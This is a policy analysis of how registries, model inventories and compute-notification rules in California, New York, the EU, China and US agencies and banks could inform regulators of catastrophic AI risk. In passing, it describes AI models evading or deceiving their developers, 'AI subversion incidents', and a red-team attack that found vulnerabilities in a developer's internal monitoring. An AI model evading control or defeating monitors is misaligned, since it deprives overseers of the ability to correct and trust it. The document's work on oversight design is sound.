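# Which widely supported AI governance measures could serve catastrophic-risk oversight

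## What a regulator of catastrophic AI risk needs to know

Catastrophic-risk oversight is the part of AI regulation that deals with very large accidents and attacks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. It competes for attention with more familiar concerns like discrimination, fraud and children's safety. A few companies hold much of the information it depends on, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require them to disclose some of it. Most of the rules are modest requirements for lists, notices and reports, and they have support from people who disagree about which dangers of AI matter most. Whether these filings would help a regulator prevent a catastrophe depends on what the regulator needs to find out.

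### Basic terms

California's definition of the danger is a convenient starting point, because its law, SB 53, has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

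- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Catastrophic risk does not include information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, or harm that builds up over thousands of small events, however large the total.

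A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so the Californian law instead uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

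Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release or without one. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why it deserves separate treatment. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Outsiders see none of this, whereas a public release leads to user complaints, press coverage and independent tests. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model used for sensitive work inside a lab, even if customers can use it too.

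The law on internal use of AI models is unsettled. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it covers internal use in separate provisions. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

### Five measures and their supporters

Five kinds of rule come up repeatedly. A registry is a list of developers, models or systems that companies must file with a public authority. A model inventory is an organisation's list of its own models or their uses. A compute notification rule requires a developer to tell the authority when a training run passes a set number of operations. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider to verify who rents its computers and to keep or report records about those customers. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an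 authority when a model has caused harm or, under broader rules, nearly caused it.

These are consensus measures that people back for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Parties set aside a dispute they cannot resolve soon and agree on an urgent practical step. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of the paper's examples. More recently, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by forecasters who think superhuman AI may arrive within a decade and two scholars who expect AI to spread about as gradually as electricity did. Both camps want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine frontier systems, and governments to employ people who can follow the technology. They also agree that very rapid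 AI progress in secret would be dangerous, although only the forecasters think rapid progress is likely.

Such a coalition can be broad. The supporters listed in *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, include the state's union federation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy, the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI developer Anthropic. Some supporters' reasons are easier to document than others'.

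The measure appeals to people concerned with everyday harms because it promises accountability. SB 53's findings mention protecting consumers and building public trust. In their work on the design of incident reporting, Wei and Heim include events that affect people's rights as well as their safety, so one system could serve both these people and those concerned with catastrophic risk. However, the evidence of support is weaker than the list of supporters suggests. The committee's analysis records that unions and parents' groups supported the bill but doesn't give their arguments. The civil-liberties group CDT (2025) commended the experts whose work informed the law for a "thoughtful exploration" of the issues, but did not go as far as endorsing a registry.

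Companies want light rules that also bind their competitors. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said it preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. It backed SB 53 because the bill made existing practice a shared requirement and relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill. Much of the rest of the industry was less supportive. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless amended. They called quarterly reports on internal risk unnecessary and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

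National-security officials have an obvious interest in knowing which foreign actors train powerful models on rented computers, but there is little public evidence on whether they support checks on the customers who rent them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that the major powers are starting to agree about the worst dangers, which is evidence of shared worry but not that any security agency wants customer checks. California's one attempt to require such checks was part of the earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, giving other reasons.

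People who fear an AI catastrophe want early warning. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, argues that governments cannot track or respond to frontier risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do.

The coalition behind SB 53 agreed on requiring documents to be filed, but not on letting outsiders check them. To meet objections, the bill's sponsors gave up independent audits and narrowed most categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm. Federal policy also discouraged state regulation. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might hinder the funding's effectiveness.

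### The six questions

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to say what information governments should ask for. It sorted that information into three groups: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Later work has mostly added detail about what happens inside the companies. Together, this literature yields six questions that a regulator of catastrophic risk must be able to answer.

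1. Who is building or running a dangerous model? Kolt and colleagues could take this for granted, since their scheme starts with developers who come forward. A regulator cannot. Kwon and Casper describe a proposed federal bill under which officials could demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only from companies they already knew to ask. New York's law obliges developers to register, which helps, though it does not reveal their internal systems.

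2. What can the model do? Useful answers include the results of safety evaluations and any evidence of dangerous abilities, such as weapons development or deception. Charnock and colleagues would add a comparison between the best internal model and the best public one. They also propose scores on standard tests of AI research skill, while conceding that the strongest models may soon max those tests out.

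3. Where do people use it, including inside the developer? For internal use, Charnock and colleagues want to know which tasks the model performs, whether it runs unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

4. Which safeguards and security protect it, and do they work? The second half is the harder one. Kolt and colleagues ask developers to describe the occasions when their procedures failed or went unused. Charnock and colleagues ask how the company has tried to break its own safeguards. They cite a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

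5. What has gone wrong, or nearly? A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For catastrophic risk, near misses may be most of the evidence there will ever be before the real thing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that governments collect confidential counts of "AI subversion incidents" from developers.

6. What comes next? Kolt and colleagues already listed upcoming training runs. The question has since grown, because developers now use AI to build AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite Anthropic's figures for research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision: 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

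Whether automated research speeds itself up depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better AI means more research labour. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it slows if *r* is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. They note that a better estimate needs data on how companies split their research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI workers. Only the companies have this data. According to the same paper, existing reporting laws either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report.

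### Three tests for an answer

A filing that addresses one of these questions is useful only if it arrives in time for the regulator to act. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. The significant-change trigger matters more because internal models change continuously. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before making Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, widely available to its staff. A quarterly report could describe such a decision, but it would come too late for anyone outside the company to influence it.

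Someone must also be able to check what developers tell the regulator. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Californian law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot confirm a report without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That is probably right about outright lies, but a written record is less help against a company that never ran a test because the results might be unwelcome. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

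Finally, the information has to reach someone with the power to act on it. Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, legal authority with the resources to respond, and independence. Few offices have all four. The problem is worse across borders. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response.

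### An example: a biological capability behind closed doors

Suppose a developer in California finishes training a model, and its evaluators find that the model can guide someone with little laboratory experience towards making a dangerous pathogen. Only employees use the model, and the company has not set a release date.

In the first week, the regulator needs to decide whether to press for tighter limits on access immediately. To do so, it needs the company's name, a paragraph on the finding, which version of the model showed the ability, how many employees can use that version, and how well the company guards the weights. A one-page report would be enough.

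By the second week, the regulator needs to know how good the evidence is. Kolt and colleagues' biosecurity checklist covers most of what the regulator would ask, including whether biologists took part in the tests, what extra tools or fine-tuning the testers used, and how much the model adds to what a determined person could do without AI. The regulator would also want an outside team to repeat the key tests.

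In weeks three and four, the regulator needs to find out whether the model still refuses under a serious attempt to defeat its safeguards, and to check the logs for who has already used the ability. An employee who obtained a working protocol out of curiosity and then deleted it would be a near miss. Soon afterwards, the regulator needs to know the company's plans, above all whether it intends to release the model or use it to train a successor. Discussing whether to leave hazardous biology papers out of the next model's training data is useful only before that training begins.

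The timetable is different under SB 53. The developer must publish a transparency report only when it provides the model to a third party. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the discovery does not qualify because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The state would therefore learn of the discovery from the developer's next quarterly summary, which could come about thirteen weeks later and would not include the underlying test data. A member of the safety staff could go to the attorney general sooner, with legal protection, if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger to the public.

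The summary would go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law lets Cal OES pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government or other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the quarterly summaries. The quarterly summary is therefore the filing least certain to reach a biosecurity expert, even though it is the most likely to reveal the problem.

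### What can transfer

Transfer means using a consensus measure for catastrophic-risk oversight, with or without amendment. Three things can transfer, though not always together.

Data are the most obvious thing a catastrophe regulator could reuse from other AI governance measures. California's incident form must record whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, and the regulator could use that entry as it stands. Other data would be less useful. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses and anticipated risks, so reading it more carefully would not help much.

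Legal powers and definitions can remain useful after their original purpose has passed. Once a statute defines frontier models and their developers, a later amendment can use the same definitions to impose a heavier duty. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions.

Staff and communication channels are easy to overlook because they appear in no filing. An office that receives routine reports has to set up secure systems, find people who can read a technical evaluation, and learn whom to call at each company. Kolt and colleagues describe these abilities as a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. One person who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has since gone to work at Cal OES. An incident desk built for everyday harms might have no useful information about pathogens and still be the only government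 office where a developer's safety team already has a contact.

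## Registries and model inventories

A public authority keeps a registry, while a model inventory stays with the organisation that owns or uses the models. An inventory can therefore hold details that would be dangerous to collect on one government server. A supervisor either inspects the inventory or receives a copy. New York, the EU and China run registries, while US federal agencies and large banks keep inventories. Of these, only New York's registry began as a response to catastrophic risk.

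### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (General Business Law, Article 44-B) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will then need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The state opened its RAISE Portal for these filings on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the governor's announcement did not name any covered companies. The portal requires a login, so outsiders cannot yet tell who has signed up.

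The statement is short. Section 1428 of the law, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires:

- the developer's legal identity and every name it trades under;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning everyone with a stake of 5% or more now or in the past five years if the company is private, but only holders of 50% or more if it is publicly traded;
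- a main contact and two backups, for inquiries from the office that runs the register or from other government bodies.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The ownership rule could show whether a foreign government's fund has bought a stake in a private laboratory. Once the laboratory lists its shares, it no longer has to report that stake unless it amounts to half the company.

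A company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The required documents probably include the disclosure statement.

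Section 1428 does not require the state to verify a statement before accepting it. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, is responsible for noticing false ones. The governor announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The attorney general set up a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Money should be less of a problem than staff. The department divides the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs, among the large developers, so in principle they would also pay for more examiners.

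The same companies must give the office more substantial documents, including quarterly summaries of internal-use risk like those in California, but New York's law expressly lets the office share these summaries with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them through a platform that state financial regulators already use. The registration form contains none of this information, but it establishes which companies must provide it.

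### The EU database of high-risk systems

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register themselves and each high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service. The duty covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and migration control. Public authorities that use one of these systems must also register and record the use.

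Annex VIII sets out the fields. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system gives:

- its name and contact details, and those of any representative;
- the system's trade name and intended purpose;
- a brief description of the data the system uses and how it operates;
- its status, for example on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the member states where it is available;
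- the declaration that it complies with the Act, any certificate from an outside assessor and, for most systems, the instructions for use.

Public authorities add a summary of their assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Anyone can read most of the database. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, while critical-infrastructure systems go on national lists. The provider writes its own entry, and nobody has to approve it. In most of these areas the provider assesses its own compliance with the Act, so the database records the provider's claim of compliance, which an authority may examine later.

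The database will have little in it for a while. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, but Article 49 does not require them to be registered in the database.

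A provider whose system falls into an Annex III area of the EU AI Act can decide for itself that the system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The Act still requires such providers to register. The Commission wanted to drop that requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Legislators kept it but simplified the set of fields, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Without those entries, an authority would have no list of the companies that had exempted themselves and would have to find them one by one.

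The same amendments narrowed some of the categories. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, excludes systems used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of "safety component", unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A catastrophe regulator would lose little from that change because general-purpose models were never in this database. The Act instead requires providers of the most powerful ones to notify the Commission separately, based on training compute.

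### China's filings and the assessment behind them

China has two overlapping systems. Since 2022, providers of certain recommendation and content-generation algorithms have had to file within ten working days of launching a service. They must give their name, the type of service and algorithm, and the field of use, and include a self-assessment. Since 2023, generative AI has had its own procedure, which is closer to licensing.

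The procedure applies to services for the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells compliance services, says that a company must complete a filing and a security assessment if it offers a model it developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. If its app only calls a model that has already been through this process, it completes a lighter registration. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handle the registrations. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) adds that live products must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users and competitors can spot a missing one.

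The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can take unfiled services offline, and app stores have to check compliance before listing a product, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had been filed, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). AppInChina puts the total at 988 by the end of June 2026, with another 598 registered applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 filings during 2025.

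China's registry is the only one here that makes a test a condition of release, which is a large advantage, but the test mostly covers risks that aren't catastrophic. TC260-003, the technical document that guided the assessment from 2024, listed 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Providers had to test samples of the model's answers against those risks. The document also told them to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to misuse for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A Chinese regulator who wanted to add one would already have the forms, the local offices and the power to withhold a filing number. New York's office has no equivalent power, because section 1428 provides no grounds for rejecting a complete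 and accurate statement.

### Inventories in US federal agencies

American agencies must list their own uses of AI every year and send the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Each entry covers one "use case", meaning a tool applied to a task, such as sorting benefit claims or reading satellite images. Entries in recent inventories typically give the tool's purpose and outputs, its stage of development, and whether the use could seriously affect people's rights or safety. OMB publishes the combined list.

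GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly the same total, but its growth rate implies a starting point of about 2,100. The two outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 list. FedScoop also attributes part of the growth to NASA, which disclosed more of its research uses than before. The count therefore reflects what agencies report and is at best a rough guide to how much AI they use.

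GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reviewed the civilian agencies' early AI inventories and told fifteen agencies to add required information and bring their data into line with the instructions. Progress since then has been uneven. *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, from FedScoop, reports that the Small Business Administration published its 2025 inventory, its first public one, two months late. These agencies were describing their own software at the request of a White House office, and they usually had no trade secrets to protect. Private developers have more sensitive information and more reason to withhold it.

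Some gaps are deliberate. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the inventory requirements, as GAO noted in a later review of generative AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify once a year that they use commercial off-the-shelf AI instead of listing each use, which OMB considers impracticable. This is sensible administratively, since nobody needs a separate entry for every civil servant who drafts emails with a chatbot, but that chatbot may well be the most capable model the agency uses.

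### Inventories in banks

Banks have kept model inventories for much longer, because a bad model can cost them a great deal of money. A bank may rely on hundreds of models to price loans, detect fraud and decide how much capital to hold. American bank regulators issued joint guidance on managing the risk of error and misuse in 2011. It recommended an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. For each one, the bank was to record:

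- its purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on that use;
- its inputs, its outputs and any other models it depends on;
- whether it was working properly, when staff last updated it, and any exceptions to policy;
- who was responsible for developing and validating it;
- when validation took place, when the next round was due, and how long the model should stay valid.

Banks sort the models in their inventories into tiers, so that a model behind billions of dollars in loans gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts branch staffing. People who did not build a model validate it by checking its reasoning, monitoring its performance and comparing its predictions with what happened. Banking law gives examiners access to a bank's records, so they can ask for the inventory, choose a model from the top tier and read its validation report.

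In April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The inventory remains a core element, along with validation and monitoring, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Two other changes make the guidance a weaker precedent. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak.

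The oldest and most detailed inventory practice does not cover frontier models, even when a bank uses them, but its method is still worth borrowing.

### Two lists against the six questions

New York's disclosure statement and the EU's entry for a high-risk system give a regulator of catastrophic risk very different things.

| Question | New York disclosure statement | EU database entry |
|---|---|---|
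| Who is building or running it? | Legal and trading names, owners, addresses, three contacts | Provider's name and contact details, any representative |
| What can it do? | Nothing | Intended purpose, with a brief account of data and operation |
| Where do people use it? | Nothing beyond the developer's office addresses | Member states where it is available; uses by public authorities |
| What protects it? | Nothing | Declaration of conformity, any certificate, usually instructions for use |
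| What has gone wrong? | Nothing | Status, which may show a recall without the reason |
| What comes next? | Nothing | Nothing |

New York's column is nearly empty, but it is more useful for catastrophic-risk oversight because it covers the relevant companies. The EU entry contains information on five questions, but the answers describe a product such as a hiring tool or a credit model. Even the answer on safeguards concerns that product's compliance, and would not show whether a thief could copy the weights of the underlying model.

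New York's answer to the first question also has gaps. The state uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would not have to register, whatever it had trained. Eden (2026) points out in *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the legislature's latest amendments, that the attorney general has no practical way to compel a Chinese developer with no US presence to comply, even if New Yorkers use its model. The current text does not solve this. The office would also need other evidence, such as a cloud provider's customer records, to find developers that do not register.

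### What a list of uses leaves out

Critics often object that lists organised by use miss general capability, unreleased models, and models that anyone can download and run. All three criticisms are largely right, though for different reasons.

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, built on a general-purpose model that could also help someone make a pathogen. The software's entry in the EU database accurately describes the ranking of applicants, which is what an employment regulator needs. It doesn't mention the biological capability, because the intended purpose determines which rules apply. Adding a field for the name and version of the underlying model, which the 2024 fields don't explicitly include, would help a little. The field wouldn't reveal the capability, but if an evaluator later found a hidden flaw in the model, a regulator could search the database for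 every registered product that depended on it and know whom to warn.

American inventories have a related problem in that they omit many of the models a catastrophic-risk regulator would care about most. OMB does not require agencies to itemise off-the-shelf products, and the bank guidance excludes generative AI. General-purpose models are awkward to list by use because they have too many uses, and neither exclusion has much to do with catastrophic risk.

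Registries can miss unreleased models because of what triggers a filing. China's generative AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, and the EU's apply when a system goes on the market or into service for a high-risk purpose. A developer could train the most capable model in the world and use it internally for a year to write code without having to register it under either set of rules. New York is better in one respect, because developing a frontier model is enough to require registration. But each company files a single statement regardless of how many models it has, so developing another model doesn't change the filing.

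Bank inventories show that a list can cover unreleased models. The 2011 guidance organised them by model and included models still under development, since software that customers never see can ruin a bank. The complaint that lists miss unreleased models is therefore correct about lists of uses and public services, but not about all lists.

Open-weight models are harder to track through a registry because their developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and alter them without the developer's knowledge. A registry can record who published the weights and when, but the developer has no list of users to provide, and the model may be running on thousands of machines in dozens of countries. Someone who removes the safeguards has no reason to register the modified version.

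Under New York's definitions, modified versions of such a model could easily go unregistered. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the original developer is covered if it is large enough and operates in the state. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the model probably isn't covered, because the compute threshold applies to what each developer has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of that amount. Fine-tuning could therefore remove every safeguard without requiring anyone new to register.

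China's system covers more of this ground than the others. A company that downloads a model and offers it to the Chinese public on its own servers must make its own filing, even if the model's developer already has one. China Daily reports that DeepSeek, whose open-weight models people use worldwide, is on the list. The filings therefore let the CAC identify many of the companies in China that offer models like DeepSeek's to the public, but they don't cover people who run the models privately or servers in other countries.

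Requiring every user to register would not fix this. Nearly everyone who complied would be harmless, and a regulator looking for a bioweapons project would have more records to search. A registry is useful if developers file before they upload a model, while they can still decide not to release it. New York lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the release, so even a report that revealed a serious problem could come too late. For an open-weight model, a filing a few weeks before release would be more useful than a much longer one on release day.

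### What a thin list is still good for

The best defence of registries is that they give a regulator a reasonable place to start, with a company's name and telephone number. New York's form would not reveal the discovery in the earlier pathogen example. But if a whistleblower reported it to the office, staff would know which legal entity to address and have three people to call, whose role also includes answering other government bodies. Without that list, the office could lose days going through a general inquiries address and a law firm.

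Registration also creates a unit of regulation, the thing that a legal duty attaches to. New York places the duty to operate lawfully, the share of the office's costs and the quarterly summaries on the large frontier developer, while the EU attaches its duties to the system. The choice limits what a later rule can do. New York could add a duty on weight security in a sentence or two, because the company that controls the weights is already on its register. The same duty would fit poorly in the EU database, because the provider of a hiring tool may never have had access to the weights.

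Adding fields may not require new legislation. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 authorises the office to make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could apparently add fields for the number of frontier models in internal use and the date of the most recent training run. A company might object in court that the office may only "consider" such requirements, not impose them. The office could reasonably reply that its general power to make rules covers them, but no court has tested this argument.

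Fields can also be removed, which weakens this defence. The EU simplified its entries for self-exempted systems before the high-risk rules had even taken effect, and American bank regulators loosened a practice that had lasted fifteen years. Unless someone pushes hard for extra fields, a list can contain little information for decades, as the US inventory of industrial chemicals did. The point about legal contacts still holds, because they are useful from the first day.

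### Turning a bank inventory into a register of internal models

If DIGIT, or a regulator with similar powers, wanted a register of each developer's internal models, the 2011 bank fields would be a better starting point than the portal's form. Most of those fields could be kept with different content.

| Bank inventory field | What a frontier developer would record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
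| Purpose | Main internal job, such as writing code, running experiments or training a successor | Where do people use it? |
| Actual or expected use | Teams with access, number of users, longest unsupervised run, permission to change code or start training | Where do people use it? |
| Restrictions on use | Forbidden tasks, who can lift the restriction, and who holds versions without refusal training | What protects it? |
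| Inputs and related models | Parent model, broad types of training data, and other models that produced or graded the data | What can it do? |
| Whether it works properly | Latest results for biology, cyberattack, deception and AI research, with the exact version tested | What can it do? |
| Exceptions to policy | Skipped tests, disabled monitoring and near misses | What has gone wrong? |
| People responsible | A named person who can cut off access at any hour, and the head of the safety review | Who is building or running it? |
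| Validation dates | Who tested it, whether they were independent of the builders, and when the next test is due | What protects it? |

The register would also need three items that have no good counterpart in a bank's model inventory: the training compute used so far, where copies of the weights are and how well the developer guards them, and the developer's plans for the next training run and for release. Banks worry about faulty models but seldom about stolen ones, and they don't usually use their models to help build new ones.

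Developers could base some of this on work they already have to do. New York requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased weights, reviews a model before extensive internal use, and handles the risk that a model will get around oversight. The register would show what happened when the company applied that general policy to a particular model.

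Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, so a registry with an entry for each one would soon be too long to read easily. It would be better to give each family of closely related models one entry and add a line when a version gains a dangerous ability or wider permissions. The entry should begin when anyone outside the training team first uses the model. Waiting until release, as the EU and Chinese lists do, would be a mistake.

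Sorting models into tiers would keep the work in proportion to the risk. Banks assign models to the top tier mainly by how much money a wrong answer could cost, but an inventory for catastrophic-risk oversight should use capability and access. A model that can plan a cyberattack, or that can start training runs without a person's approval, belongs in the top tier even if only twenty employees use it. An older model that summarises meetings can stay in the bottom tier, with an entry of a few lines. Independent testers would then work through the top tier first.

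The register should mostly stay with the company, because a central file showing which unreleased models can help with weapons, and where their weights are, would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Bank examiners get access to inventories on request, and AI examiners could do the same, with the company also sending the regulator a short extract whenever a model entered the top tier. That extract would have to be compulsory. If it were voluntary, a regulator could find it missing and have no grounds to object, as can happen with inventories under the current bank guidance.

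In the pathogen example, the entry would change within days of the evaluators' discovery. The biology result would move the model into the top tier, and the regulator would receive the extract with the version number, the number of employees with access, and the name of the person who could switch that access off. An examiner could then visit and read the rest without waiting for the next quarterly summary.

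The register would also reveal tests that a company had avoided running. If a company had not run the latest biology test, for example, a bank-style inventory would show no result beside a due date that had passed, and an examiner could ask the person named in the entry why.

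## Notifications triggered by training compute

A compute notification can reach an authority sooner than a registry entry. Companies usually register because they have a product to launch or a business to run, but a compute notification depends on the size of a training run, and developers plan large runs months before they have anything to sell. The EU requires these notifications, and the US federal government required them for almost fifteen months, until January 2025. California and New York use their compute thresholds only to decide which developers and models their laws cover, so a developer already covered doesn't have to tell either state when another run exceeds the threshold.

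### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the usual estimate:

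training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula became popular through a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models the formula should count only the active parameters.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (10^12) × (15 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 10% below the US states' threshold of 10^26.

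A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of the run. With 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, the example run takes 130 days and passes the EU threshold on day 15. The two methods should give similar answers, so an auditor can use one to check the other, and a cloud provider's records could help check both.

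Neither method is exact. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept both and allow an error of 30%. For the example model, that margin gives a range of about 6 × 10^25 to 12 × 10^25, which includes the American threshold. California's law doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer this close to the threshold could probably justify an estimate on either side of it.

### What later training adds

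Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

California counts the compute used for initial training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used for everything meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including generating synthetic training data.

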